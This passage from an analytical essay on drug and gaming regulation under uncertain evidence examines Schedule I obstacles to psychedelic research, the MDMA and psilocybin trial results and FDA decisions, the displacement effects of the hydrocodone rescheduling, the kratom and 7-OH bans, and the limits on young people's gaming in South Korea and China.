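Nutt describes the obstacles in Britain. A Schedule 1 licence took about a year to get and cost around £5,000, including police checks and extra security for the drug cabinet. Only four hospitals had one, although any hospital could hold heroin. Import licences expired after eight weeks, often before the university and the supplier had finished their paperwork. His team needed a licence for placebo cannabis too. When he wrote, they were on their third and the placebo still hadn't arrived. One manufacturer quoted him at least £100,000 for 100 doses of psilocybin.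 He estimates that the rules added several years to a study and multiplied its cost by about ten. This estimate comes from his own group's experience, and nobody seems to have measured the delay and expense across the whole field.

Trials in North America were delayed too. After Canada's health regulator and an ethics board had approved the design of a trial of MDMA for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), the researchers needed more than four years to get permission to import the drug. In the United States, the FDA cleared the first trial of MDMA for PTSD in November 2001, but the DEA did not issue a licence until February 2004. Some of that wait was because an ethics board approved the trial and then reversed its decision.

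Broad bans also stopped work on drugs that nobody had meant to restrict. Nutt and his colleagues were developing relatives of MDMA to treat the involuntary movements of Parkinson's disease when shops began selling similar compounds for recreation. Britain banned the whole group, and the project ended because some of its laboratories could not afford licences.

Stigma made funding harder to find. Nutt writes that investors often regard work on illegal drugs as condoning drug abuse, and grant-makers and ethics committees were also wary. Studies of harm faced less resistance. In 2002 *Science* published an experiment suggesting that a single night's dose of MDMA could do lasting damage to a monkey's brain. The researchers retracted the paper a year later, after discovering that they had given nearly all the animals methamphetamine instead because of a labelling mistake. When a field has many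 studies of harm and few of benefit, a drug will tend to look worse than it is, even if every study is conducted honestly.

### The reply that licences were available

Nutt and two co-authors had argued against these rules in 2013, writing that research on Schedule I drugs had almost completely ceased. Defenders of the rules can reply that no law ever banned the research. The 1971 United Nations convention on these drugs allows scientific use by authorised people, and researchers who persisted did get licences, Strassman after about two years. The Multidisciplinary Association for Psychedelic Studies (MAPS), which Doblin founded in 1986 in response to the MDMA ban, took the drug from animal studies to two phase 3 trials, the large trials that normally come just before an application for approval.

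The reply is correct about the law, but it does not show that the restrictions did little harm to research. A requirement that adds two years and several thousand pounds to a study will deter scientists who are only mildly curious about a drug, and such scientists do much of the early work on any new treatment. The scientists who remained mostly believed in psychedelics already, and were often funded by charities that did too. This probably made it harder to satisfy regulators when they later asked whether the trials were free of bias.

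The public may have gained little from the research rules. Nutt could find no case of a Schedule I or II drug reaching the street from a research laboratory. He also doubts that the bans reduced recreational use, because dealers sell the drugs everywhere. This argument is weaker, since a drug can be easy to find and still have fewer users than it would if it were legal. Nutt studies these drugs and campaigns to change the law, so his figures may be somewhat high. Still, he proposes only that governments move the drugs to Schedule 2, which would keep them illegal on the street but let hospitals and universities hold them as they hold opioids.

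American officials have moved closer to his view. In 2025 Congress simplified registration for some Schedule I research. In 2026 a federal health agency acknowledged in a report on psychedelic medicine that Schedule I had hampered studies for decades, according to *States Should Start Planning Now For FDA Approval Of Psychedelics* (Angell, 2026).

### What the trials found

If these drugs turn out to be useless as medicines, the ban did patients little harm beyond keeping them from knowing this. The main trials so far suggest that the drugs have some therapeutic effect, but it is hard to say how large.

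| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDMA, first phase 3 (2021) | 90 with severe PTSD | Three MDMA sessions or three placebo sessions, with the same therapy | 67% against 32% no longer had PTSD |
| MDMA, second phase 3 (2023) | 104 with moderate or severe PTSD | The same | 71% against 48% no longer had PTSD |
| Psilocybin, phase 2b (2022) | 233 with treatment-resistant depression | One dose of 25 mg, 10 mg or 1 mg | Symptoms at least halved after three weeks in 37% at 25 mg, against 18% at 1 mg |
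| Psilocybin, first phase 3 (2025) | 258 with treatment-resistant depression | One dose of 25 mg or placebo | Score fell 3.6 points further on a 60-point scale |

The encyclopedia article *Resilient Pharmaceuticals* gives the same MDMA percentages but calls them remission rates. They are the shares of patients who no longer met the criteria for a diagnosis. Fewer patients reached remission, which means having almost no symptoms left. In the first trial, 33% did so with MDMA and 5% with placebo, and in the second, 46% and 21%.

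Placebo patients also improved a great deal, presumably in part because they spent 42 hours with two therapists. The benefit of adding MDMA is the difference between the groups, which was 35 patients in every 100 in the first trial and 23 in the second.

Even this difference may overstate MDMA's effect, because patients can usually tell whether they have taken the drug or a placebo, a problem known as functional unblinding. In the second trial, 94% of the patients who took MDMA and 75% of those who took the placebo guessed correctly which they had been given. Someone who has waited months for MDMA and realises that she has taken the placebo may feel let down and report more symptoms, while a patient who can feel the drug working may expect to recover and report fewer. The people who scored the symptoms did not know who had taken what, but they relied on what the patients told them. The manufacturer,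 Lykos Therapeutics, maintained that unblinding was very unlikely to explain the effect (Clinical Trials Arena's *FDA rejects Lykos MDMA therapy, asks for another Phase III trial*). It may well be right that unblinding doesn't explain all of the effect, but nobody knows how much it does explain, and more trials of the same design wouldn't settle this.

Psilocybin trials are also hard to blind. Giving some patients a low dose instead of a placebo helps a little, since everyone can truthfully be told to expect psilocybin, but most people can tell 25 mg from 1 mg. In the latest figures, reported by Kuntz (2026) in *NDA Submission Complete*, 39% of patients in the second phase 3 trial had a clinically meaningful response by week 6 after two 25 mg doses, against 25% after a single dose in the first. "Clinically meaningful" means a fall of at least 25% in the symptom score, half the usual threshold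 in depression research. The two percentages come from different trials, so the second dose may not explain the gap, and neither can be used to judge the drug's effect without the matching figure for a control group.

Patients also had other treatments during the ban, so they lost only whatever benefit psychedelics would have added. In a 2021 trial of 59 patients, researchers at Imperial College London found no significant difference between psilocybin and escitalopram, a common antidepressant, on their main measure of depression.

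### The refusal of 2024 and the applications of 2026

In June 2024, the FDA's outside advisers voted 9 to 2 that the data did not show MDMA therapy to be effective, and 10 to 1 that its benefits did not outweigh its risks. In August the agency refused approval and asked for another phase 3 trial (Pharma Manufacturing, *FDA rejects Lykos MDMA PTSD drug*, 2024). Hostility to the treatment seems an unlikely reason, because seven years earlier the agency had given it "breakthrough" status, which is meant to speed development (Yale Journal on Regulation, *Psychedelics and FDA Approval*).

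Psychedelic Alpha's *FDA Publishes Lykos Therapeutics’ MDMA Complete Response Letter (CRL)* quotes the agency's reasons. Lykos had not recorded "positive" adverse events such as euphoria, which regulators need in order to judge whether people will abuse a drug. Inspectors found that at least two sites had failed to report other adverse events. The data did not establish how long the benefit lasts. Many participants had taken MDMA before, and people who have enjoyed a drug are more likely to volunteer for a trial of it. According to Reason, Lykos answered that participants who had used MDMA before did no better than the rest. In the same month, a journal retracted three papers that drew on the earlier Canadian trial because therapists had behaved unethically towards a participant.

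Schedule I did not cause most of these failures. It does not stop a licensed sponsor from recording that a patient felt euphoric, and MDMA would have been just as hard to disguise under a different schedule. The ban may have contributed indirectly by leaving the work to a small charity and its offshoot instead of an experienced drug company, but an old compound with no patent might not have attracted such a company anyway.

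Resilient Pharmaceuticals, formerly Lykos, has reportedly applied again without running the new trial (MAPS (2026)). The FDA had published its final guidance on testing psychedelics a month earlier, in July 2026. Euronews' *New Zealand approves party-drug MDMA for treating patients with PTSD* (2026) reports that two psychiatrists in New Zealand may now prescribe the drug in controlled clinical settings, before the FDA has made its decision.

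Psilocybin is further along. Compass Pathways completed its FDA application for treatment-resistant depression on 9 November 2026. The non-profit Usona Institute has apparently filed one for major depression more broadly, though neither Usona nor the FDA has confirmed it (Psychedelic Alpha's *Usona Files Psilocybin for Depression NDA as Race With Compass Tightens* (2026)). Both had been counting on a voucher scheme intended to bring a decision within one or two months. Reuters reported on 12 November that the FDA had shelved the scheme, but the health department denies this. A standard review takes 10 to 12 months, so approval in 2027 is still possible (Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews* (2026)).

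Even after an approval, the DEA and individual states would have to reschedule the drug before Compass could sell it. The DEA might move only the approved product, as it did in 2018 with an epilepsy medicine made from cannabis, and leave all other psilocybin in Schedule I. In September 2026, a week after the FDA held a public hearing on the medical future of psychedelics, the DEA moved to ban several more of them by adding them to Schedule I (Gorsline, 2026, *DEA Moves To Ban Several Psychedelics*).

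### How much benefit was lost

An estimate needs the length of the delay, the number of patients who would have had the treatment, and how much it would have helped each of them.

Comparing MDMA with ketamine gives a rough idea of the delay. Ketamine is also an old, mind-altering drug that people take for fun, but it has never been in Schedule I. Researchers published the first placebo-controlled trial of ketamine for depression in 2000, and the FDA approved a version of it in 2019. The first trial of MDMA for PTSD began in 2004, and Lykos applied for approval in 2023. Both took 19 years. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that if Schedule I delayed MDMA, most of the delay came before the first trial, between 1985 and 2004. The delay would then be at most about 19 years, assuming that someone would otherwise have started a trial straight away. That seems unlikely, because they would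 have had no patent to profit from and PTSD had been an official diagnosis only since 1980.

The number of patients who could have been treated depends on the number of therapists. Each patient needs two therapists for 42 hours each, so treating 10,000 people a year would take 840 therapists, each spending 1,000 hours a year on this treatment and seeing no other patients. Over ten years, if the trial results are right, between 23,000 and 35,000 more people would have recovered from PTSD than with therapy and a placebo. If half the measured effect is due to unblinding, the range falls to between 11,500 and 17,500. If all of it is, there was no loss, and patients were spared the side effects. The 10,000 patients a year and the ten years are invented, and further research could not replace them with real figures because they describe a history that did not happen. Better trials could still narrow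 the uncertainty about the effect on each patient.

Research on alcoholism, which stopped just as it had become promising, is probably the strongest case for a real loss. In 2022 researchers in New York published a trial of psilocybin in 95 people with alcohol dependence. Those who took it drank heavily on about 10% of days over the following eight months, compared with 24% for those who took an antihistamine. Most participants could tell which drug they had taken, a common weakness of psychedelic trials. But the result agrees with the LSD trials of the 1960s, and researchers could have run the same trial in 1975 if they had been able to get the drug, the money and the permission.

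Some of the loss occurred whether or not the treatments work. If MDMA therapy is no better than therapy alone, a good trial in the 1990s would have spared patients the risk and expense of seeking it illegally and let donors fund something else. The rules on research delayed that answer too, and there is no evidence that they kept any drugs out of the illegal market.

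## Hydrocodone and kratom: where users go when supply is cut

Hydrocodone is an opioid painkiller that Americans mostly took in tablets such as Vicodin, which combine it with paracetamol. It was already known to be dangerous when the DEA made it harder to get in 2014. Overdose deaths in the United States had been climbing since 1999, in large part because doctors prescribed so many opioids. Because the restriction responded to a known harm, it doesn't show how to act on uncertain evidence. It can help show where users go when supply is cut, because researchers could observe one of the places they might turn to. The case of kratom, a plant with opioid-like effects, does involve uncertain evidence, because the DEA tried to ban it in 2016 without knowing how much harm it did.

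### Fewer prescriptions

On 6 October 2014 the DEA moved hydrocodone combination tablets from Schedule III to Schedule II. Doctors could now prescribe them in fewer circumstances, and patients could no longer get automatic refills. *Effect of restricting the legal supply of prescription opioids* (Martin, Cunliffe and colleagues, 2018) cites a 26% national fall in prescriptions between June 2013 and June 2015. That period begins 16 months before the change, so the figure may include some earlier decline. Government researchers who compared the year after the change with the year before found 22% fewer prescriptions and 16% fewer tablets. Most of the drop came from lost refills. Doctors prescribed other opioids about 5% more often, which offset only part of the drop.

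The number of tablets fell by less than the number of prescriptions, which suggests that doctors prescribed more tablets at a time. Surgeons in Michigan sent patients home with about seven more tablets after the change, presumably because patients could no longer phone for a refill. The total number of tablets they received over 30 days did not fall significantly.

### The online drug markets

Prescription records don't show who went on to buy drugs illegally. *Regulating quasi-legal markets*, a study of state laws on pain clinics, notes that moves into illicit markets have always been difficult to measure. Martin and colleagues partly got around this problem by studying cryptomarkets, hidden websites where people buy drugs with Bitcoin and rate the sellers. Their software visited 31 of the largest about once a fortnight between October 2013 and July 2016. They estimated sales from customer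 reviews, which buyers leave for roughly 71% of purchases.

Martin and colleagues used an interrupted time series. In this method, researchers fit one trend to measurements from before an event and another to those from after it, then estimate how far the later figures differ from what would have happened without the event. Anything else that changed at about the same time can produce the same pattern, so Martin and colleagues also tracked both other prescription drugs and sellers outside the United States.

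By July 2016, prescription opioids made up 13.7% of drug sales by American sellers, compared with a modelled 6.7% without the new rule. Their share stayed flat outside the United States. Sales of prescription sedatives, stimulants and steroids showed no significant change in either place. A general rise in demand for medicines online would probably have increased those sales too, so the comparisons support a link between the new rule and the rise in opioid sales.

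The size of the effect is much less certain. After the change, the opioid share rose by 3.9 percentage points a year. Over the 21 months to July 2016 that comes to 7 points, the whole gap between 6.7% and 13.7%. In the model, therefore, the share seems to stay flat without the change. But it had already been rising by about 2.4 points a year. If that had continued, the share would have reached about 10.9% anyway, and the change would explain less than 3 points of the gap. (The paper's equation can also be read as adding the 3.9 points to the earlier trend, in which case the effect would be the full 7 points, but the published table and confidence intervals fit that reading less well.) The earlier trend is itself very uncertain, because it is based on only about a year of data and has a standard error of 4 points.

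These figures are also market shares, which can rise because people buy less of something else. Martin and colleagues could not count total sales because the software misses part of each site. Among American sellers, the share held by heroin and other illicit opioids fell by 4.2 percentage points a year after the change. This fall was statistically significant, although the abstract lists no significant change for these drugs. Some of the new pill buyers may have been heroin users, for whom pills were quite possibly safer.

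Cryptomarket customers are also thought to be mostly men under 25, who are not typical of people with chronic pain. So the study is decent evidence that some displacement happened, but it gives no estimate of *s*, the number of users in every 100 who switched. Other studies that Martin and colleagues cite found that some people moved to weaker painkillers containing codeine and others to heroin and fentanyl.

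Total harm can rise even when most users switch to a milder drug, if a few switch to a much worse one. Suppose 30 users switch, 28 of them to a drug half as harmful as hydrocodone and two to one that is 20 times as harmful. The average *k* is then 1.8, so total harm among the 30 rises by 80%. A survey of 30 patients could easily miss the few users who account for most of the harm.

### Overdoses and pain patients

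Hydrocodone deaths recorded on US death certificates stayed between about 3,000 and 3,300 a year from 2011 to 2016, with no obvious effect from the rescheduling. Deaths involving fentanyl rose from about 1,900 in 2013 to 4,200 in 2014 and 18,300 in 2016. Hydrocodone was still in Schedule III for the first nine months of 2014, so displaced hydrocodone users cannot have started that rise, though they may have added to it.

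In West Virginia, overdose deaths began shifting from prescription to illicit opioids around the time shipments of opioid tablets started to fall, in the third quarter of 2011, according to *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*. Because this was before the 2014 rule, it is harder to blame that rule in particular, but more plausible that cuts to the legal supply in general push some dependent users towards heroin.

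The best argument for the change is that it may have stopped people from starting to misuse hydrocodone. The share of American students in their final year of school who had taken Vicodin without a prescription in the past year fell from 4.8% in 2014 to 2.0% in 2017. The decline had begun years before, so the rule can explain only part of it. But if fewer teenagers find leftover tablets at home, the rule may save lives a decade later, which a study ending in 2016 would miss.

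For people already taking the drug, the evidence is less favourable. In an online survey during the first hundred days, many pain patients said they could no longer get hydrocodone, and more than a quarter reported suicidal thoughts. Patients with bad experiences were more likely to answer, so the survey isn't a reliable measure of how common these problems were. A better study, published in 2021, followed more than 113,000 Americans on long-term opioids of all kinds. Those whose doctors reduced the dose had 9.3 overdoses or withdrawal crises per 100 patients a year, compared with 5.5 among the rest. Doctors may have cut doses for patients who were already in trouble, which would exaggerate the difference.

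If both patterns are real, the DEA could have kept much of the benefit and done less harm by applying the stricter rules to new patients first.

### Whether prohibition favours stronger drugs

Martin and colleagues also found that fentanyl sold least of the four main prescription opioids in the three months before the change, but had become the second best seller by July 2016. They connect this with the "iron law of prohibition", the claim that tighter enforcement pushes illegal markets towards more potent products. The reasoning is that a smuggler's risk depends largely on bulk, which also gave bootleggers in the 1920s a reason to prefer spirits to beer. Fentanyl is far stronger than heroin by weight, so an envelope can carry what would otherwise need a parcel.

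The order of events partly fits. Oxycodone, which is stronger than hydrocodone, gained ground at about the time of the change, and fentanyl later. Martin and colleagues suggest that people came looking for hydrocodone and then found other drugs for sale. But fentanyl is cheap to make, and traffickers were mixing it into American heroin in the same years, so it might have taken over these sites even if the rules on hydrocodone had stayed the same.

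The mechanism is believable, but "iron law" is too strong a name for it because legal sellers also compete on strength, as kratom sellers did.

### The kratom ban that the DEA withdrew

Kratom is a tree native to Southeast Asia, where people have long used its leaves as a substitute for opium. Americans buy it in shops and online as powder, capsules or drinks, and some take it for pain or to get through opioid withdrawal. The most abundant active compound in the leaf is mitragynine, but it also contains small amounts of a more potent one, 7-hydroxymitragynine (7-OH).

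On 31 August 2016 the DEA announced that it would put both compounds, and with them the whole plant, in Schedule I. It relied on an emergency power that Congress created in 1984 (Congressional Research Service, *DEA Scheduling Actions on Kratom*, 2016). Under this power, the DEA has to consider only three of the usual eight factors, and it can place a drug only in Schedule I. The placement lasts two years and can be extended for a third. The agency must give 30 days' notice, but it did not think it had to invite public comment.

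DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2016) relied mainly on seizures, calls to poison centres and deaths. Poison centres took 660 calls about kratom from 2010 to 2015, with the yearly number rising from 26 to 263. The agency also counted 30 deaths. Nine were in Sweden and involved a product called Krypton, which contained a second opioid that does not come from kratom. The agency did not estimate how many people used kratom, so these counts could not be converted into a risk per user. It also did not estimate what users would do after a ban. It called it "especially concerning" that people were taking kratom in place of other opioids. If kratom is less dangerous than heroin, this substitution is one of the main benefits of leaving it legal.

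Users protested, and more than 140,000 people signed a petition. Pain News Network's *DEA Withdraws Plan to Ban Kratom* (2016) reported that some members of Congress also objected. The DEA withdrew its notice on 13 October, a move that the lawyer Karla Palmer called "unprecedented in recent memory" in *Ut Oh … Not So Fast … DEA Withdraws Notice of Intent* (2016). In the Federal Register's *Withdrawal of Notice of Intent to Temporarily Place Mitragynine and 7-Hydroxymitragynine* (2016), the DEA invited comments after all and asked the FDA to speed up its scientific evaluation. The protests were good evidence that people valued kratom but much weaker evidence that it was safe, since people who depend on a drug will also fight to keep it.

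The health department later recommended Schedule I, but withdrew the recommendation in 2018. Brett Giroir, the official responsible, warned that a ban could leave people in severe pain, lead some of them to use heroin or fentanyl, discourage them from telling their doctors about their use, increase stigma and stifle research. His warning covers nearly all the harms a restriction can cause.

Researchers have since learned a little more about the risk. Medical examiners in 27 states recorded kratom as a cause of 91 overdose deaths between July 2016 and December 2017, but it was the only drug they found in just seven of them. The FDA later gave volunteers single doses of up to 12 grams of leaf and saw no serious ill effects. Neither finding is much evidence about the effects of taking kratom every day for years. Still, the FDA's trial would have been harder to run if kratom had been in Schedule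 I.

### Banning the concentrate

Meanwhile, manufacturers learned to convert mitragynine into 7-OH and sold it as tablets, gummies and liquid shots. In July 2025 the FDA recommended scheduling certain 7-OH products, but wrote in *Agency alerts health care professionals and consumers of 7-hydroxymitragynine risks* that it was "not focused on natural kratom leaf products". Chemists had developed related opioids by modifying kratom compounds in laboratories, and two of these also reached shops, according to the DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026). Federal drug law controlled neither the leaf nor 7-OH while this happened, so prohibition can hardly have been the main cause of these new products.

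Diaz (2026) reports in *DEA Reevaluates Regulations on 7-OH and Other Kratom-Linked Opioids* that poison centres recorded 593 cases involving 7-OH in 2025 and 901 in the first half of 2026. These counts also lack a denominator. The FDA had received 169 reports of harm by October 2026, including 21 deaths, but the reports don't establish that 7-OH alone caused the harm. The new restriction is therefore still a precaution taken before the size of the harm is known, though the warning signs are stronger than they were for kratom leaf in 2016.

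In July 2026, the DEA announced a plan to ban 7-OH above a threshold and three related opioids at any strength. One of the three, MGM-16, did not seem to be on sale yet, but a website had listed it as a future product. The agency included it to keep users from switching to it once 7-OH was restricted. Drug Policy Facts' *DEA Announces Its Intent to Place 7-OH and Three Related Substances* quotes the agency's concern that leaving it out would "create a regulatory loophole".

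The three related drugs went into Schedule I on 26 August. The American Kratom Association, an advocacy group, sued because one of them, mitragynine pseudoindoxyl (MGPI), may occur in trace amounts in ordinary kratom leaf. In October the government proposed thresholds for that compound too. It filed the order covering 7-OH and MGPI on 4 December, and the order is due to take effect on 9 December 2026 and last two years, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Schedules Dec. 9 Effective Date* (2026). Associated Press' *Trump officials issue a ban on synthetic kratom* (2026) confirms that the order spares products made from the plant.

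A product falls under the order if it fails either of two tests:

- It contains more than 1 milligram of 7-OH, MGPI or the two together per gram of solid or millilitre of liquid.
- It contains less than 100 times as much mitragynine as 7-OH and MGPI.

The second test exists because a manufacturer could pass the first by adding filler. A 15-gram gummy with 15 milligrams of 7-OH would be within the concentration limit, but it would need 1,500 milligrams of mitragynine to pass the ratio test.

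The ratio may ban more than officials intend. In 2016 the DEA quoted an analysis in which mitragynine made up 66% of the plant's alkaloids and 7-OH 1.6%, a ratio of about 41. Leaf with that composition would now be illegal. The health department presumably has newer measurements in which leaf contains less 7-OH, but a shopkeeper can't tell how much is in the leaf they sell without a laboratory test.

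### Leaf or concentrate

Banning only the riskiest form of a product leaves its users a milder alternative. The same option exists for strong drink and for individual features of a chatbot. In the net-gain formula, the milder alternative lowers *k* for the people who switch. The example below uses invented numbers for 100 users of 7-OH. It assumes that kratom leaf is 0.3 times as harmful to them as 7-OH and that illegal opioids are five times as harmful.

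| | Ban the concentrate | Ban the leaf as well |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 30 | 50 |
| Move to leaf | 50 | 0 |
| Move to illegal opioids | 5 | 15 |
| Carry on | 15 | 35 |
| Harm prevented | 45h | -10h |

The wider ban makes more people quit, but total harm rises because ten more people move to illegal opioids. It would prevent more harm than the narrow ban only if over 35 of the 50 people who would have moved to leaf quit instead, and even more would have to quit if any of the others turned to illegal opioids. The table leaves out people who only ever used the leaf. They would lose access to it under the wider ban too, and some might turn to something worse.

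The argument depends on the leaf being milder as people use it. Someone used to concentrated 7-OH may take a lot of leaf to get the same effect. A narrow ban also costs more to enforce, because police have to send samples away for testing, and chemists can keep inventing compounds it doesn't cover.

Some critics think even the narrow ban goes too far. In *Why Temporary Schedule I Placement Is the Wrong Approach for 7-OH*, the R Street Institute accepts that concentrated products can cause dependence, but doubts that prohibition will reduce the risks more than regulation. It also objects that Schedule I hinders research. A minimum age and a cap on the dose per package would leave adults a legal supply and might remove much of the danger. Nobody has shown which approach would work better, partly because nobody knows how many people use 7-OH or what they would take instead.

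Kansas may provide some evidence. It put kratom leaf and concentrate in Schedule I together on 1 July 2026, according to *DEA files intent to temporarily move 7-OH, 3 related substances* (Weakley, 2026). Researchers can compare its overdose deaths with those of states where the leaf is still legal, although differences in enforcement and other conditions will complicate the comparison.

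## Limits on young people's gaming in South Korea and China

South Korea and China both limited young people's gaming by law while scientists were still arguing about whether it harmed them. Online gaming should be easier to study than the use of hydrocodone and kratom. Researchers who studied those drugs had to guess how many people switched to something else, because people who buy drugs illegally leave few records. Game companies log how long every account plays, but they rarely share their logs, and a log can't show whether a 14-year-old is playing on his mother's account.

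### The Korean curfew

From 20 November 2011, South Korea barred companies from providing online games to anyone under 16 between midnight and 6 a.m. The shutdown law, which many people called the Cinderella law, aimed to prevent addiction and make sure children slept, according to *Status and Problems of Online Game Regulations for Juvenile Protection* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2015). Thailand had asked companies to adopt a similar curfew in 2003, but teenagers easily got around it with other people's identification. Korea made its curfew compulsory, and a separate law required everyone who signed up for an online game, including adults, to verify their identity.

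Opponents challenged the curfew in the Constitutional Court, arguing that it violated teenagers' freedom to play, companies' freedom to do business and parents' right to raise their own children. The court upheld it in 2014 by seven votes to two. *South Korea's Late Night Gaming Ban for Kids Ruled Constitutional* (Global Voices, 2014) quotes one critic who complained that the decision declared children under 16 "human beings without free will".

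The curfew did not cover mobile games, and children increasingly played on their phones. *Korea to lift game curfew for children* (Bahk, 2021) reported that the government gave this as a main reason when it announced in August 2021 that it would abolish the law. The government also said that children now spent their time online mainly on videos and social media. The law probably did not cause this shift, because teenagers in countries without a curfew also moved to phones. But the shift meant that the law restricted less and less of what kept children up at night.

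A dispute over Minecraft, a building game popular with children, hastened the repeal. Microsoft, which owns the game, announced that it would apply the curfew to under-16s when it merged its account systems, and teenagers protested. The curfew ended on 1 January 2022. *Shutdown System Abolished from 2022* (Han, 2021) reports that parents can still have games blocked at hours they choose for children under 18, though only larger companies must offer this.

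### Three and a half minutes

Choi, Cho and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use*, compared adolescents aged 15 or under with older ones, who were exempt from the night-time gaming curfew. They used an annual national survey with almost 244,000 respondents between 2011 and 2015. In 2012, the first full year of the curfew, daily internet use among the younger group fell by 3.6 minutes relative to the older group. The difference was 3.2 minutes in 2013 and was no longer statistically significant in 2014 or 2015. The curfew had no detectable effect on internet addiction or hours of sleep.

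A small change in the average can reflect a large effect on a few children. If one child in 20 gave up an hour of play after midnight and nobody else changed their habits, average playing time would fall by three minutes, about what the survey found. But if those children had gone to bed instead, average sleep should have risen by about three minutes too, and a survey this large could probably have detected that. They may have stayed up doing something else.

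Girls, pupils with poor grades and those who exercised little reduced their internet use more than others, and for longer. This is mildly encouraging, since pupils with poor grades may have had the most to gain. Another Korean paper, *A Study on the Effect of the Policy of Online Game Shutdown* (2014), found that neither the curfew nor the system for parents affected how long young people played. Both evaluations appear to rely on what teenagers said about their own habits, and people are bad at estimating how long they spend online.

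### China's limits

China went much further, restricting the daytime as well as the night.

| Period | When under-18s could play online games | Maximum in an ordinary week |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 to August 2021 | 1.5 hours a day, or 3 on public holidays, and never between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. | 10.5 hours |
| From September 2021 | 8 p.m. to 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays | 3 hours |

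China's government said its 2021 rule was meant to stop minors from becoming addicted to games and to protect their physical and mental health. Players have to register under their real names with an official identity document, and companies check these details against a national database. When a minor's time is up, the game logs them out. By one estimate, the rule affected 107 million young players.

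Children get around these checks by registering with a parent's identity card, getting a relative to pass the face scan, or borrowing or buying an adult's account, according to *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023). Surveys of parents and pupils suggest that about a third of minors have used a parent's account. *Video Games*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites a survey in which 77% registered with someone else's identity. The larger figure also covers identities borrowed from older friends, and may include children who did this only once.

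Industry-affiliated sources nonetheless claimed that the policy had "solved video game addiction", according to Leon Xiao, who studies the regulation of games, in University of York's *Effectiveness of video gameplay restrictions questioned in new study* (2023). According to figures published in 2022, the share of minors who played for less than three hours a week, or not at all, rose from 68% to 75% after the 2021 rule. So about a quarter still played for at least three hours a week, the legal maximum.

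### Seven billion hours of play

The largest independent study, *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023), found no sign that the limits worked. It analysed records from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games. The records covered 7 billion hours of play in China in the 11 weeks before and after the 2019 rule. They contained 2.4 billion player profiles, more than the population of China, so many people must have had several.

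Zendle and colleagues defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on six days of the week. In an average week, 0.77% of profiles met this definition before the rule and 0.88% did afterwards, which made the odds of heavy play 1.14 times as high. The researchers had decided before seeing the data that only a ratio of 2.0 would matter in practice, so they did not conclude that the rule had backfired. Heavy play rose more over the same weeks in Belgium, Poland and Sweden, which had no such rule. When the researchers repeated the analysis for the 2021 rule, heavy play rose again, from 0.44% to 0.59%.

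The records did not include players' ages, so Zendle and colleagues could not separate minors from adults. This matters because minors seem to account for little of the playing time. Tencent, China's largest games company, attributed only 6.4% of playing time on its games to minors in September 2020. A minor who kept to 1.5 hours a day could not play for more than four, so full compliance would have eliminated heavy play among minors. If minors also made up 6.4% of the heavy players in Unity's records, the overall figure would then have fallen from 0.77% to 0.72%, a ratio of about 0.94. The researchers had decided that a fall would matter if it was large enough to give a ratio of 0.5, so they would have found no meaningful change even if every minor in China had obeyed the law.

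Tencent's figure comes from after the 2019 rule, and minors may have had a larger share before it or in other companies' games. But even if every minor had obeyed the rule, heavy play would have halved only if minors had accounted for about half of it. Zendle and colleagues acknowledge that a rise among adults could hide a fall among minors, yet they think an ineffective policy is the most plausible explanation. Their data don't justify that much confidence. The data do show that the rule, which was meant to limit play by minors, did not greatly reduce heavy play in the population as a whole.

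The study has some indirect evidence about circumvention. New installations fell by 7% after the rule, so there was no rush to open new accounts. Children could still have borrowed a parent's existing account, which doesn't require creating a new one.

### A survey that recorded age

Wang (2026), in *Restricting Video Games in China*, used a national household survey that recorded respondents' ages and found that the 2021 rule sharply reduced minors' gaming. According to an earlier version of the paper, the study used 1,360 responses from 2020 and 2022 to compare high-school pupils aged 16 and 17 with those aged 18 and 19, who could play as much as they liked. It estimated the rule's effect as the change in gaming among the minors minus the change among the older pupils, after allowing for differences such as sex and parents' education.

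| Outcome | Estimated effect on minors |
|---|---|
| Time online | 56 minutes a day less, from an average of 259 |
| Playing online games at all | 11 percentage points lower, from 58% |
| Playing every day | 8 points lower, from 24% (weak evidence) |
| Time spent studying | No detectable change |
| Position in class | No detectable change |
| Happiness, life satisfaction and enjoyment | 0.23 to 0.28 standard deviations lower |

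The 56-minute estimate is right only if minors would also have spent more time online without the rule. Their average time online fell by only about 19 minutes between 2020 and 2022, while older pupils' time rose by about 56 minutes, so roughly three quarters of the unadjusted difference between these changes comes from the older pupils' increase. Minors' time might have risen too, since 17-year-olds and 18-year-olds in the same schools lead similar lives, but both surveys took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when habits were changing for many reasons.

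The effect may also have been larger than Wang's estimate. At boarding schools, 18-year-olds seem to have cut down on daily gaming too, though the rule did not apply to them, perhaps because games are less fun when their room-mates can't join in. If the rule did lead them to play less, the gap between them and younger pupils understates the rule's effect.

Yang and colleagues also found that gaming fell. Among the 459 adolescents they followed in rural China, average play on smartphones dropped from about 3 hours a week to 2.4 over a year. Their evidence is weaker because they had no unrestricted group for comparison and sent out the first questionnaire in September 2021, when the rule was already in force.

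Wang's estimate also concerns only a tightening of existing limits. Xiao (2025), in *Mainland China's 2021 restrictions on under-18s' video game time*, criticises the wording of another study, which reads as if young people had faced no limits before 2021. Cutting permitted hours from 10.5 a week to three may have quite a different effect from imposing a three-hour limit where there was none.

### How both findings can be true

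Nearly every figure in both studies could be right. Wang asked a small number of people of known age about everything they did online. Zendle and colleagues had a vast number of profiles without ages, and looked only at play in games that used Unity's tracking service. The teenagers in Wang's study could have halved their gaming without visibly changing Unity's totals.

Displacement could have widened the gap between the results. Unity's records come mostly from small developers, while Tencent and other big companies have said they enforce the limits. If a boy used to play a Tencent game for three hours a day and now plays a small developer's game for one, his total play has fallen but his play in Unity's records has risen. Zendle and colleagues raise this possibility, though they warn against reading much into a change as small as the one they found.

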